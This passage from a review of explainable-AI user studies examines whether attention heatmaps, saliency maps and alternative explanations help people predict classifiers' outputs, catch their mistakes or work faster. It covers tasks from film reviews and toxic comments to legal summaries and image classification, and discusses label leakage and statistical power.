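Sparse attention gives many words a weight of exactly zero. Hard attention selects some words and hides the rest from the part of the model that makes the prediction. Both require a different classifier, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others.

Attention beat gradients by almost 16 points on film reviews. That difference is too large to be explained by the choice of reviews, but it comes from only two readers. The 6-point difference on sentence pairs could be chance. The tie between attention and erasure is unsurprising, because this version of erasure repeatedly blanks out the word with the highest attention weight and reruns the classifier. On film reviews, the words selected by the two methods overlapped by 85% on average.

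These scores don't show that highlighting helps someone who can read the whole text, because nobody in the experiment saw a full review, with or without highlights. The readers may also have been judging the texts, not predicting the classifier's output. With the attention words, they matched the classifier on 89.25% of film reviews and the true label on 88.25%. On sentence pairs, they matched the classifier on only 72.00% and the true label on 82.75%. Treviso and Martins had removed the pairs whose true label was "neutral", but the classifier could still predict "neutral", which may have widened the gap.

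### How a highlight gives the answer away

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot is clever, but the ending is dull" as negative. A reader without highlights sees one favourable word and one unfavourable word, and could guess either label. A reader who sees "dull" highlighted will guess "negative" and be right. The highlight gives away the label for this review, but the reader still doesn't know whether "dull" always outweighs "clever" or whether the classifier accounts for negation, and so is no better prepared to predict its label for "A clever film, and never dull".

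In the extreme case, a highlight can simply be a code for the label. Pruthi and colleagues describe a program that highlights the first word of a text for one label and the second word for the other. Anyone who knew the code would predict every label correctly, even if the highlighted words were uninformative, such as "the" and "film".

Treviso and Martins faced this risk with the program in the last row of their table. They trained it together with a simple machine reader to help the reader recover the classifier's label. When the program always had access to that label, the reader recovered 99.92% of labels on film reviews, but the program kept sending the same few words. To discourage codes, they banned common words such as "the" and gave the program the label only 20% of the time. People then did very well on film reviews. On sentence pairs, however, the two programs apparently communicated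 in a way that people couldn't follow. The machine reader recovered 93.50% of the labels, while people recovered only 58.00%, the worst human result in the experiment.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes adjusting the score for leakage. The method sorts the texts by whether a machine reader can predict the label from the explanation alone, measures the benefit of the explanation within each group, and averages the two results. Pruthi and colleagues object that this can fail when nearly every explanation leaks, because if only one doesn't, that text determines half the score.

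Another response is to show explanations only during practice, so that they can't leak the labels of the test texts. Researchers still disagree about whether this is necessary for highlights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained model in place of people and keeps the highlights in the test, on the grounds that they add no information to the input. But the choice to highlight "dull" and not "clever" adds information that reveals the label, even though both words were already in the review.

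### Highlights in practice but not in the test

Hase and Bansal gave students 16 practice examples with the classifier's labels and had them predict its labels for other texts. The students then saw the same practice examples with explanations and repeated the test. In another version, students predicted how the classifier would label an altered text after seeing an explanation for the original. Across both versions, LIME scores improved accuracy on film reviews by 0.99 points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +11. None of the other four explanation types had a clear effect on film reviews either. Some students said that by the time of the test, they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

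None of those explanations used attention weights, but Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test with some that did. They divided 30 crowdworkers into three groups. One group saw highlights based on attention, one saw highlights based on LIME, and one saw random highlights. Each worker studied 40 film reviews with highlights and then predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new reviews without them. The classifier was wrong on half of the reviews.

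| Highlights during practice | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Attention | 69% |
| LIME | 68% |
| Random words | 75% |

The attention group did slightly worse than the group with random highlights, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). With ten people per group and 20 test reviews each, the true benefit would have to be about 13 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of a significant result, and larger if the workers differed in skill. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one. Random highlights might also distract people or make them read more carefully, so the comparison doesn't show whether attention highlights are better than no highlights.

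Attention highlights did help language models that Pruthi and colleagues trained to imitate the classifier. In the main experiment, only the practice texts had highlights. After training on 1,000 of them, one model agreed with the classifier on 91.5% of new reviews if it had trained without highlights, 91.3% with LIME highlights and 93.9% with attention highlights. The training method pushed the model's own attention towards the highlighted words, which might have favoured attention highlights. But attention highlights also helped a model with no attention mechanism, raising its agreement with the classifier from 71.1% to 78.1% with 4,000 practice texts. So the highlights contain usable information about the classifier, but people may need far more than 40 examples to extract it.

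Highlights can also make predictions worse. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024), 36 computer science students predicted whether a detector would label a document as written by a person or a machine. Their accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% (p = 0.006) after they studied LIME's word-importance scores for other documents. SHAP, which also scores words by importance, and Anchor, which gives if-then rules, made no significant difference. No group repeated the test without explanations, so the study can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of a second attempt. This matters less for comparing the three methods, of which LIME had the worst result.

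### Editing a text to change the prediction

To predict a label, people have to weigh everything in a text, which may be too much to learn from a few examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) added an easier test of whether people had learned anything. Participants guessed whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake, and then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence or change its label. They could reword the review and change irrelevant details, for example by replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but they could not change the experience it described.

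The choice of task also reduces the problem of true labels, because people are bad at spotting fake reviews. They are right about 60% of the time, while the study's two classifiers were right almost 90%. One was a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a transformer.

The 173 participants worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two practice reviews so that they had less to remember. During practice, the highlights and the classifier's confidence changed as participants typed. During the test, they still saw the confidence but no highlights. The highlights came from LIME, integrated gradients (which add up gradients as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual text) or the weights of a linear model, not from attention weights.

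| Classifier and help during practice | Labels guessed correctly | Predictions flipped in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no highlights | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear model, its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, no highlights | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
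| BERT, weights of a linear imitator | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, imitator's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The results combine guesses on practice and test reviews, because participants always guessed before they saw any highlights. No type of help significantly improved the guesses. For LIME, the 95% interval runs from −5.5 to +5.4 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Even people who had seen the linear model's actual weights had trouble predicting its output.

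Participants paid attention to the highlights, making far more than a fifth of their edits to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. With integrated gradients, people flipped 23.6% of BERT's predictions during practice, compared with 15.0% in the control group, but this advantage almost disappeared in the test. They evidently could use the highlights to choose which words to change, but learned little that they could apply to a new review.

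The word lists had a lasting effect. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT and showed participants the 20 words that counted most towards each label, along with highlights based on the imitator's weights. In the test, these participants flipped BERT's predictions 18.7 percentage points more often than the control group (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). A highlight on "family" shows that the word mattered in one review, so a reader needs many reviews to see a pattern that the list gives directly. The lists still didn't improve people's guesses, probably because someone who knows a few influential words can push a prediction in one direction but can't add up the effects of a whole review.

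### When readers give their own answer

Even when people know they should predict the model's output, their prior beliefs can affect their predictions. González and colleagues connect this to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it is believable. For example, people reject the valid argument "all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" more often than the same argument about cats. Time pressure makes the bias stronger, which is a concern in studies with crowdworkers, who earn more per hour if they work fast.

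In the experiment, 123 crowdworkers tried to predict which phrase a model would select from a Wikipedia passage to answer a question. The highlights showed gradients or integrated gradients, not attention weights, and stayed visible while people made their predictions. One of the two models was fairly competent, and the other was the word-matching model described earlier, which ignored the question's meaning.

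| Model and highlights | People gave the model's answer | People gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, none | 45% | 46% |
| Competent, gradients | 79% | 81% |
| Competent, integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Word-matching, none | 16% | 48% |
| Word-matching, gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Word-matching, integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |

Integrated gradients did better with the competent model, but plain gradients did better by 11 points with the word-matching model. Someone who studied only the competent model would have recommended integrated gradients, which worked less well when people had to set aside their own answers.

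The highlights clearly helped people override their beliefs, but leakage may account for much of the benefit. The ten highlighted tokens were those that most affected where the model's answer began and ended, so they may often have included the answer itself. With the competent model, integrated gradients also raised the share of people who found the correct answer from 46% to 88%, as one would expect if people were reading the answer off the highlights.

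González and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked people to choose the better of two models from their highlights. With integrated gradients, people chose correctly 95% of the time when the alternative was the word-matching model, but only 52% of the time, about chance, when it was a moderately good model, even though the two models still differed clearly in quality. Highlights that help people spot a very bad model may therefore be no help in comparing two reasonable ones. With plain gradients, people chose correctly 89% of the time against the word-matching model and 85% against the moderately good one.

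Language models used in place of participants also tend to give their own answers instead of predicting the classifier's. Poché and colleagues gave them practice examples with several kinds of explanation, including LIME scores, then tested them on texts without explanations. Most models improved only slightly. On film reviews, they gave the true label almost every time, regardless of what they had seen. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

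Replacing the labels' names with terms such as "Class_1" stopped the language models from answering directly, but explanations could then leak which real label each term stood for. An "explanation" that did nothing else scored higher than all the other concept-based explanations. Removing explanations from the test doesn't prevent this leak, because the language model can learn during practice what the terms stand for.

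Other recent studies have moved from highlights towards explanations in words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted how another model would answer altered questions. Explanations that described the most important parts of the input helped most when they cited whole sentences, and more fluent wording didn't reliably help further. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human participants, but they read a model's own account of its behaviour rather than seeing which words it weighted.

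## Do highlights help people catch a model's mistakes and trust it only when it is right?

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. A person sees each answer, with or without highlights, and makes the final decision.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the person follows | 40 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Wrong answers the person follows | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
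| Total agreement with the model | 60 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 60 | 60 |

With highlights, the person agrees with the model more often, but ten extra errors cancel out the ten extra right answers, so the score is unchanged. The person also becomes worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Without highlights, they follow 67% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. With highlights, they follow 83% and 75%, a gap of 8 points. The score does not fall only because the model is right more often than not. Highlights that supported appropriate reliance would widen the gap.

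The experiment that tested this most directly with attention highlights found no effect on people's accuracy or on how often they agreed with the model. In two experiments on legal documents, people worked much faster with attention highlights, but neither experiment measured whether they still caught the model's errors.

### Toxic comments and an unreliable model

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) had 480 crowdworkers judge comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers first had about 50 other people rate each comment. The crowdworkers then predicted what share of those people had called it toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more than three quarters.

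The model used hard attention, so it based its prediction only on the words it selected, which the interface highlighted in red. Training encouraged the model to select everything toxic, so when it classified a comment as harmless, the interface usually highlighted little or nothing.

On randomly chosen comments, this model picks the right one of the four ranges 86% of the time, so people could improve their scores by agreeing with it more, whether or not they understood it. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues chose 96 comments on which the model was right only half the time, according to older ratings from at least ten people per comment. Under the new ratings, its accuracy on these comments fell to 37.5%. The instructions warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable". Participants earned five cents for each correct answer.

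Each participant judged 48 comments in one of six conditions, with 80 people per condition. Agreement in the table is the share of comments for which the participant chose the same range as the model, whether or not they could see its prediction.

| What participants saw with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement | Missed toxicity | False alarms | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.544 | 0.432 | 0.276 | 0.179 | 10.16 |
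| Highlights | 0.514 | 0.436 | 0.353 | 0.133 | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.315 | 0.160 | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 0.524 | 0.533 | 0.337 | 0.139 | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one highlighted passage | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.357 | 0.116 | 10.65 |
| Prediction and highlighted keywords | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.346 | 0.135 | 9.88 |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model more often (p < 0.001). Their accuracy rose on comments where the model was right and fell where it was wrong. The model was right on 37.5% of comments and people agreed with it on 53.5%, so they must have accepted at least a quarter of its wrong predictions. Adding highlights changed accuracy and agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points.

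This null result is more informative than most because Carton and colleagues used simulations based on a pilot study to choose a sample size with an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in accuracy. If the pilot was a good guide, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 1.8 points, and the 95% interval for the effect of adding highlights to the prediction is about −3.6 to +3.4 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely. However, the model predicted "not toxic" for about half of the comments, and these had few highlights or none. An overall benefit of 3 points, which the experiment could have missed, might mean a benefit of 6 points on the other comments.

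Highlights changed which mistakes people made. When participants saw highlights without a prediction, the rate of missed toxicity rose from 0.276 to 0.353 (p = 0.004) and the rate of false alarms fell from 0.179 to 0.133 (p = 0.034). Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic ones elsewhere. When the prediction was visible, adding highlights also raised the first rate and lowered the second, but neither change was significant.

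Highlights also tended to lower participants' agreement with predictions that a comment was toxic and raise their agreement with predictions that it was not. This is probably because readers can decide that a red word is harmless in context, but have nothing to dispute when no words are red. A forum mainly worried about missing abuse could therefore be worse off with highlights, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

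The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. When the prediction was visible, they cut the time per comment from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds (p = 0.032), and the effect remained after the experimenters removed 22 participants with very low accuracy. But people who saw neither the prediction nor highlights took 10.16 seconds, so highlights only offset the delay from showing the prediction.

It is also unclear whether people needed attention highlights to get this benefit. The keywords in the last row of the table came from a simple linear classifier that ignores context. They worked about as well as the attention highlights on every measure, although the experimenters hadn't chosen the comments to bring out differences between the two.

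The experiment differs from real moderation in several ways. The participants had no training, saw comments without the surrounding conversation and had no community rules to apply. The sample contained far more toxic comments and model errors than usual, which may have made people more suspicious of the model. They also saw the prediction at the same time as the comment, and might have relied on it less if they had formed their own opinion first. The highlights were all one shade and never marked words that made a comment seem harmless. But Carton and colleagues also suspect that better highlights wouldn't solve a more basic problem, because people can usually find the potentially offensive words in a short comment themselves, and the hard part is judging how others will take them. That is a reason to try written explanations with moderators instead.

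### Why the colours need a direction

Highlights might help more in tasks that are hard for people but easy for a model. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked crowdworkers whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. A linear model got 86.3% of the reviews right and BERT got 90.9%, while people without help did only slightly better than chance.

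In the experiment that included attention, 480 people judged 20 reviews each. The interface highlighted the ten words that mattered most to a model but did not show the model's answer. The highlights came from one of three sources:

- BERT's attention weights, specifically those that the first token gave to the other words in the final layer, averaged over 12 heads
- LIME scores for BERT
- the linear model's own weights

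Half of the participants in each group first studied ten example reviews with highlights and correct answers. This tutorial improved accuracy, but only to about 70%, far below either model's. Participants were most accurate with the linear model's highlights, less accurate with LIME and least accurate with attention. All of these differences were significant (p < 0.001). Participants' ratings partly matched this order. Of those who studied the linear model's examples, 85% found them useful, significantly more than for either kind of BERT highlight.

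The comparison is unfair to attention in one respect. Highlights from LIME and the linear model were red for words that suggested a deceptive review and green for words that suggested a genuine one. Attention weights can't make this distinction, so all the attention highlights were blue.

In another of the paper's experiments, which used only the linear model and gave every participant a tutorial, red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. When the interface showed the model's most important words in blue, people did no better than without highlights (p = 0.67). Attention may therefore have come last because its highlights lacked a direction, even if it picked out equally useful words. No group in the attention experiment worked without highlights, so we can't tell whether attention highlights helped at all. The result for blue highlights suggests that attention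 highlights helped little, but it comes from a different model and a different way of scoring words.

Red and green highlights probably help because they reveal the model's answer. Showing that answer alongside the coloured words did not significantly improve accuracy further. When a model is right 86% of the time, people can become much more accurate by following it, even if they never notice its mistakes.

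Of the 320 participants who saw red and green highlights, 26 (8.1%) outscored the linear model on their 20 reviews, which Lai and colleagues saw as a hopeful sign. But luck could explain nearly all of these cases. If a person who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 86% of the time judge the same 20 reviews, and their mistakes are unrelated, the person will score higher about 7% of the time. Participants who saw the model's answers did trust the correct ones more than the incorrect ones. However, all of them also saw highlights, so there is no comparison group, and the highlights may have had no effect on trust because some fake reviews are easy to spot without help.

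Interviews with 16 graduate students suggest why people gained so little from the examples. All 12 who studied highlighted examples said they were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine. The word "Chicago" suggests a fake review because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention more specific places. A reader who doesn't know this can't tell when the pattern will fail, such as in a review of a New York hotel that compares it with one in Chicago.

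### Faster legal work

Highlights could save time by helping people find the relevant passages in long legal documents. In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) used a network with attention to predict the outcomes of legal cases and highlighted the case text according to the network's attention weights. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of their decisions.

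Branting (2020) put this more strongly in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, writing that the approach "proved ineffective for decision support". A test with 61 people can't establish that, since it could easily miss a benefit of a few points.

Still, Branting gives a good reason to expect little from such highlights. People in a legal dispute need explanations in terms of legal requirements or the facts of the case. For example, a company that claims someone else's web domain must show, among other things, that the domain name is confusingly similar to its trademark. Highlighting the two names doesn't show which requirement they bear on, or whether the case meets it. The alternative system first predicts 46 factual features, such as whether the domain name contains the whole trademark, then uses them to predict the outcome.

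The results were much better when people used attention highlights to check a summary. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, studied a network that generates short summaries of the allegations in court cases of 10 to 100 pages. Legal editors check each summary against the case and correct it. The network computes a separate set of attention weights for each word it generates, so the researchers averaged these sets, smoothed the result over five-word windows and displayed it in shades of blue.

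Two editors, each with more than ten years' experience with the editing software, reviewed 11 cases with attention highlights and 11 without. Three weeks later, they tried highlights that did not use attention weights but marked whole sentences whose wording resembled the summary. The table shows the median seconds per case.

| | Editor 1 | Editor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First round, no highlights | 131.7 | 170.7 |
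| First round, attention highlights | 73.3 | 83.5 |
| Second round, no highlights | 72.2 | 128.0 |
| Second round, matching sentences | 117.0 | 129.5 |

Across both editors, attention highlights reduced the median time from 147.95 to 82.89 seconds (p = 0.0018), while highlighting the matching sentences saved almost no time. One editor began with attention highlights and the other without them, and they swapped sets of cases, so neither practice nor easier cases can readily explain why both were faster with attention highlights. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain, because Editor 1 was as fast without any highlights in the second round as with attention highlights in the first. Practice or a different set of cases can evidently change an editor's speed as much as the highlights did.

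Norkute and colleagues did not measure the quality of the edited summaries, so the editors may have saved time by checking less. Less checking would matter because in an earlier blind test, only about 75% of the network's summaries were publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those written by editors.

The interviews suggest that highlights can help editors catch mistakes but can also lead them to trust the system too much. When a summary wrongly described an insurance dispute as a car accident, the highlighted text helped an editor notice and correct it. Editors also found details in the pale blue text that they could add to a summary. But one said that the highlights showed the system had looked at the whole case, which "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". An editor also felt confident that a case involved no injuries because the pale highlights would have marked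 them. The same reliance on missing highlights may have led people to overlook toxic comments. It was especially risky for the editors because the network had no attention weights for anything after the first 4,800 words, so that text was never highlighted.

Both editors agreed that they trusted the summaries when they had attention highlights, and were neutral when they had matching sentences. In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) had 30 people check the topics that a model had assigned to medical articles, half of which were wrong. The participants liked the system better when it showed its confidence and highlighted influential sentences, but they were no better at deciding when to agree with it. Those highlights came from a linear classifier, not from attention.

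A larger experiment confirmed that attention highlights can save time. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) used the same summarising network with 206 students from nine American law schools. The students read three legal complaints and answered questions about them. The experimenters randomly gave them highlights, a one-sentence summary, both or neither.

Students without any help took 1,338 seconds on average, and those with only highlights took 941 seconds, about 30% less (p = 0.01). Students with only the summary saved no time, and those with both saved less than those with only highlights. Average accuracy was between 85.4% and 87.7% in all four groups. A statistical test found the highest and lowest groups equivalent, but it allowed for any difference under half a standard deviation, or about 7 points. The students' opinions of each case and the length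 of their written reasons did not differ measurably between groups.

This experiment doesn't test whether people trust a model only when it is right. The researchers used only complaints for which two lawyers had judged the network's summary good enough to publish, so there were no serious errors to catch. The group that saved the most time also never saw the summary. The highlights marked the words the network had given weight to while writing the summary, but for these students they were only a reading aid. Highlights may therefore speed up reading even if they don't help anyone judge a model's output.

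In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) checked whether students saved time by skipping unmarked passages. They recorded which part of the text was on screen each second. Among students who had the summary, those with highlights divided their time between the parts of each complaint in much the same way as those without. On one of the three complaints, they also moved through the text more uniformly. This suggests they weren't skipping unmarked passages, but scrolling shows only which screenful of text a student had open, and students may still have skimmed the unmarked words within it. The comparison also left out the students who had only highlights, the group that saved the most time.

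### Checking written answers

None of the experiments above tested attention highlights on answers written by a modern language model. The legal summariser comes closest, but it is an older design trained for a single task. The results may not carry over, partly because a long answer contains many claims and the attention weights differ for every word. A heatmap averaged over the whole answer doesn't show which part of the source supports a claim that looks doubtful.

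There is good evidence that a different kind of explanation helps people check answers to factual questions. *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studied a system that searches Wikipedia and selects a short phrase as its answer. The explanations were the sentence or passage that contained the answer, without attention highlights. This study is separate from González's work on belief bias.

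More than 500 crowdworkers each accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of which were wrong. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for rejecting an answer. Some heard the answers in a computer voice and others read them on screen. Everyone who got an explanation also learned how confident the system was. People who heard only the answer made the correct decision 57.2% of the time. The table shows results for some of the other groups. The figures for right answers follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were right.

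| What people got with the answer | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, spoken | 68.1% | 40% | about 76% |
| Confidence and sentence, spoken | 75.6% | 34% | about 85% |
| Confidence and sentence, on screen | 74.7% | 32% | about 81% |
| Confidence and passage, on screen | 77.6% | 30% | about 85% |

Adding a spoken sentence as an explanation improved appropriate reliance. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which widened the gap between the two acceptance rates from about 36 to 51 points. A whole passage gave the best result on screen, but when people heard it, their accuracy was only 70.4%, not significantly better than with the system's confidence alone. The on-screen results are harder to interpret because no group read the answers with only the system's confidence. Part of the on-screen groups' advantage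 over the spoken control group might come from reading instead of listening.

The experiment probably also overstates the benefit for everyday use. The researchers removed questions for which the system had found the right answer but the passage didn't support it, so in the remaining questions, an unsupportive passage reliably meant the answer was wrong. With a real system, people would sometimes reject a right answer because the passage didn't support it.

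González and colleagues think that explanations helped because a single passage can settle a factual question. But in a film review, one highlighted phrase can always be outweighed by another. Highlights show a reader where to look but add no new evidence. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can learn it from a Wikipedia passage, but a person judging a toxic comment already has all the text that the model used.

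Even with evidence, people accepted about a third of the wrong answers, and the same 30% of questions repeatedly misled them. In 60–65% of these cases, the explanation made the answer sound plausible without confirming it. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents and cited a sentence that described him only as a Portuguese priest and friar. In another 30–35%, the evidence repeated words from the question. For example, the system answered 30 when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, and cited a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each.

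About 40% of the people who read whole passages suggested highlighting the key items. In the baseball example, highlighting "15 teams in each league" would expose the mistake. But highlighting "30 teams" and "National League", the words that match the question and the system's answer, would make the wrong answer look even better supported.

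## Do other explanations work better, and for which tasks do heatmaps help?

In direct comparisons, other kinds of explanation have usually worked better than heatmaps, but the tests often suited the alternative. An explanation that helps with one set of images can also do harm with another. Heatmaps help most when the hard part is knowing where to look, as when a factory worker checks a product for a small defect. Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers and from saliency maps that do not display attention weights, so it applies only indirectly to attention heatmaps.

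### A study of "attention" without attention weights

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, compared five kinds of heatmap with three other explanations and with no explanation. The heatmaps came from CAM (the forerunner of Grad-CAM), Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. The paper uses "attention" for any map that highlights parts of an image, but none of these heatmaps showed attention weights, because the classifier, VGG-16, is an older network with no attention step.

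The 180 participants came from a university's psychology subject pool and knew nothing about computer vision. Akula and Zhu assigned them at random to nine groups of about 20. Everyone first saw the network's answers for a set of bird photographs, and eight of the groups also saw one type of explanation. The test then measured two things:

- justified positive trust: of the images that the network gets right, the percentage that the participant expects it to get right
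- justified negative trust: of the images that the network gets wrong, the percentage that the participant expects it to get wrong

Despite their names, these scores measure how well participants predict failures, not how much they feel they trust the network. Akula and Zhu add them together to measure "reliance". A participant who always makes the same guess gets a total of 100% however good the network is, whereas their plain accuracy would depend on how often the network is right. Suppose the network is right on 80 of 100 images. One participant expects it to be right every time, and another correctly identifies 72 of the 80 successes and 8 of the 20 failures. Both make 80 correct predictions, but the first scores 100% + 0% = 100% and the second scores 90% + 40% = 130%.

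None of the heatmap groups differed significantly from the group without explanations. Two of the alternatives, TCAV and counterfactual explanations, did significantly better than the heatmaps. TCAV estimates how much a named concept, such as stripes, contributes to an answer, such as "zebra". A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to be different in the image for the network to give another answer. Participants also found the three alternatives more useful, giving them average ratings of 6.1 to 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the heatmaps.

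The null result is only weak evidence that heatmaps don't help. With 20 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a benefit of 9 points, and the experiment would probably have missed a benefit of less than about 6 points. The paper also reports which differences in trust were significant but not the trust scores, so readers can't tell how close the heatmap groups came to the control group. The advantage of concepts and counterfactuals is more informative because it was large enough to detect even in such small groups.

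In a further test, participants rated the reliability of three networks of known quality. They saw only images that all three had classified correctly, so the answers did not show which network was more reliable. Counterfactual explanations helped most, and heatmaps helped no more than having no explanation. *GANterfactual* reports a similar advantage for counterfactual images among people without medical training. Participants who saw LIME maps instead did significantly worse on a test of how well they understood the system, although they trusted it about as much.

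### Similar examples instead of heatmaps

A much simpler alternative is to show people some of the images that the network learned from. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave 320 laypeople an image, the label that a network had chosen and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Before each question, everyone read a definition of the label and saw three typical images of it. One group got nothing more. The others also saw one of the following:

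- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which marks the region that best preserves the network's confidence
- a map of the most eye-catching object, from a program that ignores the network being explained
- the three training images with the same label that the network found most similar

The network was wrong on two thirds of the images. It made ordinary mistakes on half of these. The other half were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered almost invisibly to make the network fail. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%. The table shows the average accuracy for ImageNet, a collection of a thousand types of objects and animals, and for dog breeds alone.

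| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, similar images did significantly better than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did about as well as the map of the most eye-catching object, so any information it contained about this particular network apparently didn't help participants.

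In one test image, the network had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the heatmap highlighted the bird, as it would have if the label had been right. But the similar training images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture didn't have. People can use this kind of evidence only if they can see the difference, and with dog breeds they often couldn't. The similar images showed dogs that looked almost the same to a layperson, which made a wrong label seem right. Both the similar images and the Extremal Perturbation maps lowered accuracy significantly on dog breeds, and every group scored below 67%.

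Heatmaps look better when the mix of images is more realistic. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how accurate people would be on unaltered ImageNet pictures if each kind of case were as common as in the full collection. People shown only the network's confidence would be right 84.8% of the time, and people shown a heatmap up to 88.8%. Much of the gain is probably because the network is usually right in that mix and most of the explanations made people accept its labels more often.

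The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. Those shown similar images averaged 76.7% and those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0%, but each group had only five or six people, so the gap could be due to chance.

### Can people carry what they learn to a new image?

In that experiment, the heatmap always accompanied the image participants were asked about. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed LRP maps only on examples, so participants couldn't get the answer for a new image from its map. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 new images. For each one, they could study 12 similar examples: six in which the network had correctly found the animal, three in which it had missed it and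 three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants saw LRP maps beside the examples.

People who saw the heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). The 95% interval for the difference runs from just above 0 to about 11 points. Showing the network's scores for its ten most likely labels had no significant effect.

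This is one of the few clear benefits in a test that rules out leakage, but even the group with maps did poorly. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 images (correctly in six and wrongly in four), so a participant who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

The maps seem to have helped people mainly in predicting the network's mistakes. Participants overall predicted 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues give higher figures in their conclusion, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently for the people who saw maps. If so, and if the groups were equal in size, people without maps predicted only about 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses, while the two groups did almost equally well on images that the network got right. The researchers warn against firm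 conclusions about particular kinds of error because they had not fully balanced the order of the images.

### What the model does when part of an image is hidden

Even an accurate heatmap can be incomplete, because a network may be able to recognise an object from any of several regions. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided images into 49 squares and searched for the smallest sets of squares that preserved at least 90% of a network's confidence. Ten squares or fewer were enough for about 80% of the ImageNet images they examined. Many images had more than one such set.

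Their alternative to a heatmap, the structured attention graph, shows up to three of these sets. Below each set, it shows versions with more squares removed and the network's confidence in each version. Like the maps that Akula and Zhu tested, these graphs do not use attention weights.

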